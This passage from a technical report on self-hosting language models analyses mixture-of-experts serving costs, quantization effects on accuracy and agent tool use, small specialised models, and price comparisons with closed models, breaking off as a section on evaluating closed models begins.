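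Most modest servers are in between, partly because the experts take up memory that could otherwise hold the caches of more requests. Two H100s have 160 GB, which fits Mixtral's weights and the caches of about 62 requests of 8,192 tokens. The small dense model, with the same cache per token, would leave room for 125. At the earlier rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and with memory full, a million tokens costs about 43 cents with Mixtral and 22 cents with the small dense model, compared with 80 cents for Llama 3 70B on four GPUs. Mixtral therefore costs about half as much to run as the 70-billion-parameter model, although it uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token.

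These figures assume that the router assigns each token independently and uses all experts equally often. If it favours some experts, a batch uses fewer distinct experts, so the table gives the most that a server should expect to read. Jiang and colleagues write that comparing models by active parameters ignores memory use and hardware utilisation, that memory use depends on the total of 47 billion parameters, and that routing adds overhead. They recommend the design for batched workloads that do a lot of arithmetic for each byte read.

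### Spreading the experts over several GPUs

A server with eight GPUs could put one expert from every layer on each GPU, an arrangement called expert parallelism. When a router picks experts 2 and 6 for a token, the server sends the token's numbers to the two GPUs that hold those experts, then returns the results to where the token came from. Each GPU stores and reads only its own experts, so adding GPUs makes room for a larger model or for more conversations.

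A layer isn't finished until its busiest GPU is. With 64 tokens in a batch and two experts per token, each of the eight GPUs gets 16 tokens on average. Even if the router were equally likely to pick any expert, the busiest GPU would typically get about 21, and the others would have to wait for it. With 1,024 tokens, the average is 256 and the busiest gets about 277, which is much closer to even. This is another reason large providers run MoE models more efficiently than small providers do. A lone user would keep two GPUs busy and leave six idle. It's better for that user to split every expert across all eight GPUs, so that they all read weights at once.

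Mixtral's router picks the same expert for consecutive tokens more often than chance would. In the model's middle layer, Jiang and colleagues found that two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In the first layer the figure was only about 14%. They note that these runs can overload a GPU under expert parallelism but also make caching more useful. Someone whose graphics card is too small for the whole model can keep recently used experts on the card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. The next expert needed will then already be on the card more often than if experts were chosen at random.

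Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, argue that MoE models sacrifice operational convenience rather than accuracy. Routing causes irregular memory access, which GPU software written for dense models handles poorly, and they describe load balancing as a separate research question. Free software solves much of this for self-hosters. Mistral contributed changes to vLLM, a widely used inference program, so that vLLM could run Mixtral with specialised code for experts that receive unequal numbers of tokens.

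### What the experts specialise in

Despite their name, Mixtral's experts do not seem to specialize in subjects such as biology or law, so a hospital probably could not load only the medical experts. Jiang and colleagues counted which experts the router chose for different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. The distribution was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems.

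The patterns that did appear had more to do with syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and the spaces that indent code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. This was a small analysis of one model, so it doesn't rule out specialists in models with hundreds of smaller experts, but it does show that the name "expert" isn't enough reason to assume they exist.

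### How well Mixtral performed

Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral mainly with Llama 2 70B, then Meta's largest open model, and reran the tests on both with the same software. The table gives some of their results in per cent and includes two smaller dense models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HumanEval tests programming, MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge and WinoGrande tests common sense.

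| Test | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval | 18.9 | 26.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| MATH | 6.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K | 34.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| WinoGrande | 72.9 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 77.2 |

Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B is large in programming and mathematics and negligible on MMLU. Llama 2 was ahead on three of the twelve tests in the paper's main table, by 1 to 3.2 points, so the abstract slightly overstates the results when it says that Mixtral matches or beats Llama 2 70B on every benchmark.

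The testing method also changed some scores more than the choice of model did. The GSM8K results in the table used eight worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote over eight answers. In a second comparison, with five examples, Mixtral scored 58.4% and Llama 2 70B scored 53.6%. Both scores were 16 points lower than in the table, but the gap between the models was still about five points.

That second comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model. Mixtral was ahead by less than a point on MMLU (70.6 to 70.0) and by a wide margin on MBPP, another programming test (60.7 to 52.2), but slightly behind on WinoGrande. The instruction-trained versions were practically level on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where Mixtral scored 8.30 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.32. On a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, Mixtral's rating on 22 December 2023 was 1121, against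 1117 for both Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-3.5 model. Under the usual rating formula, a four-point lead means winning 50.6% of the votes. A tie would be a fairer description than Jiang and colleagues' claim that Mixtral surpasses these models. That was still impressive for a model that anyone could download, though GPT-4 Turbo was 122 points ahead.

The bias tests are weaker evidence. On BBQ, which asks questions designed to trigger social stereotypes, Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly and Llama 2 70B 51.5%. On BOLD, which measures how positive a model's text is when it writes about different groups, Mixtral was more positive in three of the five categories, equal for race and less positive for religious ideology. A smaller spread within a category is supposed to mean less bias, and Mixtral's was smaller for gender and religious ideology but larger for the other three. "Mixtral of Experts"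 reports a lower spread overall in one caption but more accurately describes the variances as similar in the main text.

### Separating the design from the training

None of this shows that the mixture-of-experts design made Mixtral good. Mixtral and Llama 2 came from different companies, which used different data and methods. Jiang and colleagues don't describe Mixtral's training data in any detail, but they do say it contained a much larger share of multilingual text than Mistral 7B's. That alone might explain why Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B by about six to seven points on MMLU in French, German, Spanish and Italian.

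The two smaller models in the table give an idea of how much training matters. Mistral 7B has about half as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, but it scored higher on eleven of the twelve tests and twice as high on MATH. Both models are dense, so sparsity can't have caused the difference. Mistral evidently got more out of each parameter than Meta did, and presumably would have done so with a larger dense model too.

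Mistral 7B is also the fairer model to compare with Mixtral, since the two have the same architecture apart from the experts. Mixtral scored 8 points higher on MMLU and more than twice as high on MATH. But it uses 1.8 times as many parameters for each token and was trained on different data. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers have to train dense and sparse models on the same data and with the same budget.

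#### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The standard law for dense models is

L(N, D) = L_0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss, but with diminishing returns.

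Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, added the number of experts to the formula. They trained dense models of 100 to 730 million parameters, and versions of each with 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts, on up to 20 billion tokens from one dataset. More experts always lowered the loss for the same training budget, so sparsity does help by itself by this measure, though going from 16 to 32 experts helped less than earlier increases.

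They then estimated what each model would cost to run. Adding experts raised the estimated cost roughly in line with total parameters, because the extra weights leave less memory for the KV cache, which means smaller batches and a higher cost per token. Among models that made the best use of their training budgets, those with 4 or 8 experts gave the best quality for a given running cost. However, they needed about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much training computation to match a model with more experts.

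Developers could avoid most of this penalty by making a model with 8 or 16 experts smaller than the training formula recommends and using the saved compute to train it on more data. Yun and colleagues calculated that such a model could match the best 4-expert model from the same training budget at about half the running cost. Developers who expect heavy use have good reason to do this, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time it is used.

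Their advice to use 4 or 8 experts looks dated next to the models at the end of this section. The runs were tiny by today's standards, the cost estimates came from a single machine with eight 40 GB GPUs, and every expert was as large as the feed-forward block it replaced. Later designs use many small experts, so a count of 128 or more in those designs isn't comparable to the same count in their formula.

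More recent work mostly finds the same benefit. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reviews several studies from 2024 and 2025, including one by Krajewski and colleagues that went beyond 50 billion parameters, and reports that MoE models can match or exceed dense ones with the same or less active computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law that includes sparsity. At each of five training budgets, greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. The law's error was less than half a per cent on the largest models, which the researchers had left out of the fitting.

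But those budgets count only arithmetic, and a self-hoster usually runs out of memory first. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) assumes fixed limits on both total and active parameters. Under those limits, a designer who adds experts has to make the rest of the model narrower or shallower. The paper also notes that studies of MoE design reach differing conclusions but agree that total and active parameters matter most, so a buyer can learn a good deal about a model from those two numbers alone.

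#### Removing experts

Deleting some of the experts is an obvious way to save memory. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tried this on the instruction-following version of Mixtral. They first varied how many experts each token used. Using one instead of two sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly, and using all eight improved it noticeably. The experts evidently share a lot of knowledge, which fits the finding that they don't specialize by topic.

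The pruning method chooses which experts to keep by trial and error. It generates many possible selections, tests each on a small set of examples from the task, and combines and randomly alters the best ones to make the next set. A second search then blends the weights of the deleted experts into the remaining ones. Neither search needs the gradient calculations used in ordinary training, so any machine that can run the model can also prune it.

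Liu and colleagues cut Mixtral from eight experts per layer to two and report comparable performance on a range of tasks. The cut removes 72% of the parameters and leaves 12.9 billion, the same number Mixtral uses for each token. Every token now uses both remaining experts, so the result is in effect a dense model. It needs 26 GB at 16 bits instead of 93 GB. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, deleting only half the experts raised accuracy from 53.4% to 75.4%.

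The search picks experts using examples from the task on which the pruned model is later tested. Some of the improvement is therefore probably adaptation to that task, and a model pruned for one task may be worse at others, so the results don't show that most of Mixtral is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also ran a broader test, pruning with examples from 50 of the 57 MMLU subjects and testing on the remaining seven. Their method beat other pruning methods on this test, but beating them is easier than matching the full model. Pruning is most promising for a self-hoster with one narrow task and too little memory for the full model.

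#### Sensitivity to temperature

Routing might also make a model erratic, because a small change in a token's numerical representation can send it to another expert, and random sampling might make such changes more frequent. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave 240 arithmetic problems to Mixtral, the dense model Qwen2.5-3B and another MoE model, OLMoE-7B, at four sampling settings from no randomness to a temperature of 1. Mixtral's accuracy stayed between 30.1% and 30.4%, Qwen's stayed at about 12%, and OLMoE's fell from 5.8% to 3.8%.

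Mixtral and Qwen had both been trained to follow instructions and OLMoE had not, so Grover concludes that this training, not sparsity, determines how well a model handles randomness. The experiment can't establish this because, as Grover acknowledges, it included no dense model without instruction training. OLMoE's decline could be due to its architecture, its training or both. The decline is also small, from about 14 correct answers to 9. The scoring took the first whole number in each output as the answer, which penalises a model that begins by restating the problem, and OLMoE almost never replied with a number alone. The test does show that one MoE model can be perfectly steady on short sums at normal temperatures, which weakens the case for avoiding Mixtral for fear of erratic routing.

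### From Mixtral to trillion-parameter models

Developers have since built models with more and smaller experts and a much lower share of active parameters. Guruprakash and Krithika list DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion and 41 billion for Mistral Large 3. Mistral AI also uses the design in a smaller model, Mistral Small 4, which activates 4 of its 128 experts for each token.

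The largest is Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 896 experts per layer. Each token uses 16 of them, plus two shared experts that process every token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token, plus a shared one, according to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's active parameter count as 49 billion, while some sources give 52 billion. Maier explains that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers.

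The last column below gives the least memory that 4-bit weights could need, which is the total parameter count times half a byte. It excludes any cache.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 12.9 | 28% | 23 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 336 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% | 338 GB |
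| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6 | 5.0% | 60 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 1,400 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 49 | 4.7% | 525 GB |

Actual files are often bigger, because 4-bit versions usually keep some weights at higher precision. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, lists a 4-bit file of 605 GB and recommends 630 GB of memory. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights and distributes it that way, so 1.4 TB is roughly its normal size. Just holding the model in memory would take eighteen H100s.

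From Mixtral to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 60-fold and active parameters eightfold. This suits a large provider, which can spread the weights over many GPUs and fill very large batches. Each token then takes only as much arithmetic as in a 104-billion-parameter model. But the provider also needs larger batches, because the best batch size scales with the ratio of total to active parameters, which rose from 3.6 for Mixtral to 27 for Kimi K3.

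Mixture-of-experts models also work fairly well for a single user whose machine has a lot of slow memory. Unsloth offers a version of Mistral Large 4 compressed to 233 GB, with some loss of accuracy, which fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. The machine must store the whole model but reads only a small part of it for each token.

The mixture-of-experts trade works out worst for a small office. If routing is even, eight simultaneous requests to Kimi K3 use about 120 of the 896 experts in each layer, seven and a half times as many as one request does. A server shared by eight colleagues would therefore read almost as many experts per request as it would for one person, and the experts make up most of the model. The office would still have to buy or rent enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters.

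## Experiments with small and compressed models

An office without enough memory for a large open-weight model can store the model's weights with fewer bits or choose a smaller model. The effect of using fewer bits on performance is easier to measure, because researchers can run the same model at several precisions and change nothing else. A smaller model usually differs in training as well as size.

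### Rounding weights to 4 bits

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and spreads the 16 values over the range of each group. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the basic formula for b bits, called round-to-nearest:

q = round((w − w_min) / s), with s = (w_max − w_min) / (2^b − 1)

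The file stores an integer q for each weight, plus one scale s and one minimum w_min for the group. To run the model, the software converts each integer back to a weight, w_min + s × q. In the group below, the weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 |
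| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.025. But if the last weight were 3.00, the scale would grow to 0.22, and −0.12 and 0.02 would both round to −0.08. Groups are kept small because a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight in its group. In a group of 128, storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum adds only a quarter of a bit per weight.

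Round-to-nearest does poorly at 4 bits, so most 4-bit models use a better method. GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and, as it rounds weights, adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for the errors. AWQ uses calibration data to find the weights that matter most and protects them. Both usually leave the activations, the numbers the model calculates as it processes text, at 16 bits.

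### One model at three precisions

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The table gives some of their results for the 16-bit models and for versions whose weights were reduced to 4 bits with GPTQ. Each leaderboard score is an average over a set of academic tests, and the second leaderboard uses a harder set. RULER tests how well a model uses long inputs.

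| Model | Bits per weight | Leaderboard V1 | Leaderboard V2 | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 74.1 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 73.1 | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 84.4 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 86.8 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 86.8 | 48.2 | 85.1 | not run |

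No score falls by more than 1.7 points, and one rises. Going from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one lowers scores on the first three tests by 10 to 14 points. Size matters far more than precision in this range, so a bigger model at 4 bits is usually the better use of a fixed amount of memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) tested this trade directly on models matched for memory, with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. Its scaling law favours more parameters over more bits, down to the lowest precision at which training is stable. But those models were trained at low precision, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would still work if rounded to 1 bit.

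The quality of the rounding also matters, so two files labelled "4-bit" can perform quite differently. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 on HumanEval with AWQ, a loss of 4.3 points, compared with a loss of 0.2 with GPTQ. An earlier study had reported a 10-point loss on the second leaderboard for an 8-bit version of the 405-billion-parameter model, and Kurtić and colleagues reduced it to 0.7 by tuning the method.

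The best format also depends on traffic. Kurtić and colleagues found 4-bit weights cheapest when a server handles one request at a time, and 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations fastest when it handles many. This fits the formulas for token latency, because 4-bit weights take less time to read from memory but don't speed up the arithmetic when activations stay at 16 bits.

### Which tasks suffer first

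Averages over short questions hide the worst losses. Losses can be larger in difficult reasoning, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering has many chances to go wrong. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the better of two methods, the smallest model's average score fell by 1.4 points at 4 bits and 10.7 points at 3 bits. Scores on hard competition mathematics fell up to four times as much as scores on school arithmetic. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), Lv, Zhang and colleagues found a wider contrast for the same small model at 3 bits. Its score fell by 1 point on WinoGrande, the common-sense test, but from 21.7% to 10% on a set of 120 competition problems.

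In some of these failures, the model writes the right answer and then abandons it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports this pattern in up to 52% of a quantized model's failures. The researchers gave the original and quantized models identical text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The tokens with the largest differences included words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Restarting repeatedly also uses more tokens, which would cancel some of the saving from quantization. Liu, Sun and colleagues saw longer outputs only after aggressive compression, mostly in small models, so the increase is probably small at 4 bits.

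Quantization can also reduce accuracy on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Many of the tasks asked for a fact planted in a long passage. The 8-bit versions lost less than a point on average across all tasks, and the 4-bit versions lost 1.8 to 6.9 points, depending on the method. On planted facts at 128,000 tokens, the average loss reached 23 points. Accuracy sometimes fell five times as much in other languages as in English.

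The largest loss was 59 points on the multilingual version of this test, by Llama 3.1 70B with a 4-bit format called NF4. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same format. Mekala and colleagues note that NF4 is the default 4-bit format in widely used software, so a self-hoster could use it without knowing. Kurtić and colleagues found only small losses on RULER, but they used GPTQ instead of NF4 and averaged over inputs as short as 4,000 tokens, so their results don't contradict this one.

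#### Agents that call tools

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a database search or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on simulated customer service, with another model playing the customer. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed 66.7% of telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within random variation.

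Compressing the model from 16 bits to 4 changed the agent's behaviour much more than its score. At 16 bits, 19.5% of its calls named a tool it didn't have, nearly always one that only the customer could use. At 4 bits, the share was 38.3%. The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. If the limit were two, the 4-bit version would score 16.7 points below the 16-bit version instead of 1.3. The published score therefore understates the loss for a company whose software stops after the first few errors.

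Quantization mostly made existing mistakes more frequent. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's calls to missing tools named a tool that the 16-bit model had never wrongly called. Qwen 3.6 seldom made this mistake at either 16 or 4 bits. Using 4-bit weights significantly increased errors in two of ten combinations of model and task type, while 8-bit weights did so in none. A model's errors at full precision are therefore a useful warning, though one Gemma model with an equally high error rate at 16 bits got only slightly worse. Jang and colleagues eliminated the damaged model's extra errors by instructing it to diagnose each failed call and try again.

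Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on competition programming problems, with a tool for running code. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, but the 7-billion-parameter model solved problems differently. Across three runs of 115 problems, it solved 17 without running code and 10 with the tool at 16 bits, compared with none and 25 at 4 bits with AWQ. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, a loss of nearly a quarter of its correct answers, and with so few correct answers the study could easily have missed a real decline.

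The choice of scoring can reverse a result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, measured how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recover when a tool temporarily fails. For Llama 3.1 8B with one prompt, the 4-bit version led by 17.5 points when each version was scored on the tasks it could complete when no tool failed. The two tied when scored on the same tasks, and the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points when the whole process was scored. The last figure is the most relevant to deployment decisions, since customers see whether the whole task succeeds.

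Below 4 bits, results depend heavily on the model and the method. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, advises against running its three models below 3 bits for agent work. Yet *GSQ* (2026) reduced most of the experts in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, from 4 bits to 2 with little loss in mathematics and programming. Scores on the science test GPQA Diamond dropped, which the researchers attribute partly to calibration data that was mostly mathematics and code. Very large models may tolerate rounding errors better, but these experiments differ in too many ways to separate the effect of size from that of method.

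*QuantClaw* (2026) tested six models of 9 to 744 billion parameters at different precisions on 104 agent tasks and found that the effect of precision depended strongly on the task. It proposes keeping several versions of a model and sending simple work to the cheapest. This suits a provider better than a small office, which would need memory for every version it keeps loaded.

### Training a model for low precision

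All these methods compress a finished model. A developer can instead prepare the model for rounding during training, which is called quantization-aware training. At each step the software rounds a copy of the weights, uses the rounded copy to make predictions, and applies the corrections to the full-precision originals. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would normally prevent the software from calculating useful corrections, so it calculates them as if the rounding hadn't happened. Over many steps the weights reach values that still work once rounded.

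Lv and colleagues measured the benefit at 3 bits on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% at 16 bits and 15.0% after round-to-nearest. Training the rounded model to imitate the original's probabilities raised this to 76.2%. GPTQ alone achieved much of that gain without any training, reaching 71.6%. The training used about 94,000 mathematics problems, and training on general text instead gave substantially worse results.

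Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is the best-known large model made this way. Moonshot explains in the Kimi launch post that quantization often causes substantial losses in reasoning models because their outputs are so long. It therefore used quantization-aware training in the later stages of development, with 4-bit weights for the mixture-of-experts parts, and reports roughly double the generation speed. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the file size as about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the earlier, 8-bit Kimi K2 Instruct.

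Moonshot ran all its benchmarks on the 4-bit version and published no 16-bit scores, so the launch post doesn't show how much accuracy quantization-aware training preserved. Self-hosters who download the 4-bit file do get the same model that Moonshot benchmarked, rather than a third party's compression of it. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes that quantization-aware training for Kimi K3 began at the stage where the model learns from example answers.

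The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model for phones. Rounding the model's weights after training severely reduced its quality, but quantization-aware training let the developers shrink it from 2.2 GB to 590 MB.

### Small models trained for one task

Fine-tuning a small model for a specialised task can also make up for its size. The usual technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the correction might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 0.4% as many numbers. This takes much less memory than training all the weights, and several specialised versions can share one copy of the base model.

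In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao and colleagues at the company Predibase fine-tuned ten small models on each of 31 tasks, making 310 models. With the base weights stored at 4 bits, the fine-tuned models scored 34 points higher on average than the originals and 10 points higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. GPT-4 still scored higher mainly on broad tasks such as Python programming and MMLU. Predibase served 25 of the specialised models from one 80 GB GPU. Requests for all 25 can share the hardware, which helps with low utilisation.

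The comparison gave the small models an advantage, because they had training examples for each task while GPT-4 had only a prompt. It is a reasonable test for a company with a fixed task and plenty of labelled examples, but a poor guide for one whose tasks keep changing. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

### The case for small models in agents

Agents seem to offer many such fixed tasks. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that developers waste money by sending every request an agent makes to one large general model. They say most of these requests are fairly simple, such as picking a tool or filling in a form, and that a small model, which they define as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, is good enough for much of this work, cheaper to run and easier to fine-tune. To switch, they suggest recording the agent's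 requests, sorting them into recurring types and fine-tuning a small model for each type. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), agrees and recommends keeping large models for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or judgements where safety is at stake.

Jang and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters completed 91.6% of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 95.2% at 4 bits. The 27-billion-parameter version completed 98.2% and 96.3% respectively, and the larger Gemma model completed only about 66%. A good small model can handle a conversation of about 16 turns with a known set of tools, and its family may matter more than its size.

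Agents are more likely to fail on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes 16 steps 85% of the time but 200 steps only 13% of the time. Moonshot advertises 200 to 300 tool calls in a row for Kimi K2 Thinking, and over that many steps even a small difference in reliability greatly changes the chance of finishing. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the decline, but how often they recover also depends on the model's ability.

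Small models reach their limits sooner on difficult and unfamiliar problems. Mehboob and colleagues tested four models on programming problems meant to require original reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter agent solved 21% of the easy problems at 16-bit precision and under 2% of the medium ones. None of the four models solved any of the 117 hard problems at any precision. The failure can't be attributed to size alone, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, the agents could use only Python and five tool calls, and no large model took the same test. But the results do show how sharply a small model's success rate can fall as problems of the same kind get harder.

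A large model works as a fallback for a small one only if the system can tell when the small one has failed. If the small model costs s per task, the large one costs L, and the system sends a fraction f of tasks on to the large one, the average cost is s + fL. When the large model is fifty times as expensive, this is cheaper than using it for every task until f reaches 98%. The saving is easy to achieve for code with good tests, because a failed test reveals the mistake. If the small model writes a wrong but plausible summary of a contract, the system might not notice the error and never send the task to the large model.

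### Cheap closed models as rivals

Belcak and colleagues compare small models with large ones, but a buyer can also rent a small closed model. Meta introduced one, Muse Ember, on 9 November 2026. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as built for the work agents repeat all day, such as tool calls, routing requests and extracting data. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The score is the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the cost is the average API bill per task in the index.

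| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Closed | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Closed | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 28 | $0.58 |

Both open models cost about four times as much as Muse Ember and score lower, though they look like good value compared with Muse Wonder. Ember has the same input and output prices as Claude Haiku 5.5, but it uses about a third as many output tokens and charges 60% less for cached input, which accounts for most of the cost of agent work.

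Ember's results are also some of the best support for Belcak and colleagues' argument. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of agent work, Ember scored 68.1%, level with Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra leads Ember by 21 points on the whole index. Ember's coding results were mixed, and it answered only 21.1% of factual questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. This would matter less for an agent that looks facts up than for one that relies on memory. Ember is the smallest model Meta offers, but it may still be much larger than the models Belcak and colleagues have in mind.

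A self-hoster would struggle to match Ember's price. Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so a request with a 7,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs $0.0010. The same request costs about $0.0021 on the four-GPU server running Llama 3 70B, even when that server is full. If costs fall in proportion to size, a 27-billion-parameter model would cost $0.0008 per request on a full server at the old GPU rent of $2 an hour, and the self-hoster would need about 80% utilisation to match Ember's price. At $2.74 an hour, even a full server would cost more per request than Ember. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reports that Ember's rates triple for requests above 200,000 input tokens, so the comparison changes somewhat for very long prompts.

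For harder work, the natural comparison is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives it a score of 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about five points higher. A company that compares the cost of its own server with GPT-6.2 Astra's prices will therefore overstate its savings unless it needs the better performance.

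What an open model can offer in return depends on the hardware:

- **One GPU.** Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an 80 GB H100, or about 14 GB at 4 bits. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" in August after seeing it ranked beside models many times its size. That ranking used an earlier version of the index, so its scores aren't comparable with Ember's 36.
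- **One server with eight H100s.** DeepSeek's V4 Flash, as released at the end of July, has 304 billion parameters in a 167 GB file. If V4.1 Flash is similar in size, an eight-GPU server can run it with plenty of room for users' caches, at a score of 33.
- **One server with eight newer GPUs.** Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current index in October. At 4 bits its weights need about 1,400 GB, too much for eight H200s but not for eight B300s, which have 288 GB each. A volunteer-made version of its predecessor, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, does fit on eight H200s, by storing the experts at 2.5 bits.

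Even the largest of these servers runs a model that scores 11 points below GPT-6.2 Sol, which anyone can rent by the token.

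## What an evaluator can infer with and without the weights

A buyer can use the 11-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Sol to choose between them. Finding out what causes the gap is much harder, because outsiders can't see everything that happens between a question to GPT-6.2 Sol and its answer, whereas anyone with the hardware can run K3.1 Pro's weights alone.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that this limits what scientists can conclude from experiments on closed models. They are concerned with claims that go beyond a single experiment, for example that a model is good at arithmetic or tends to agree with its users. They describe three problems, which they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

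### Three problems with closed models

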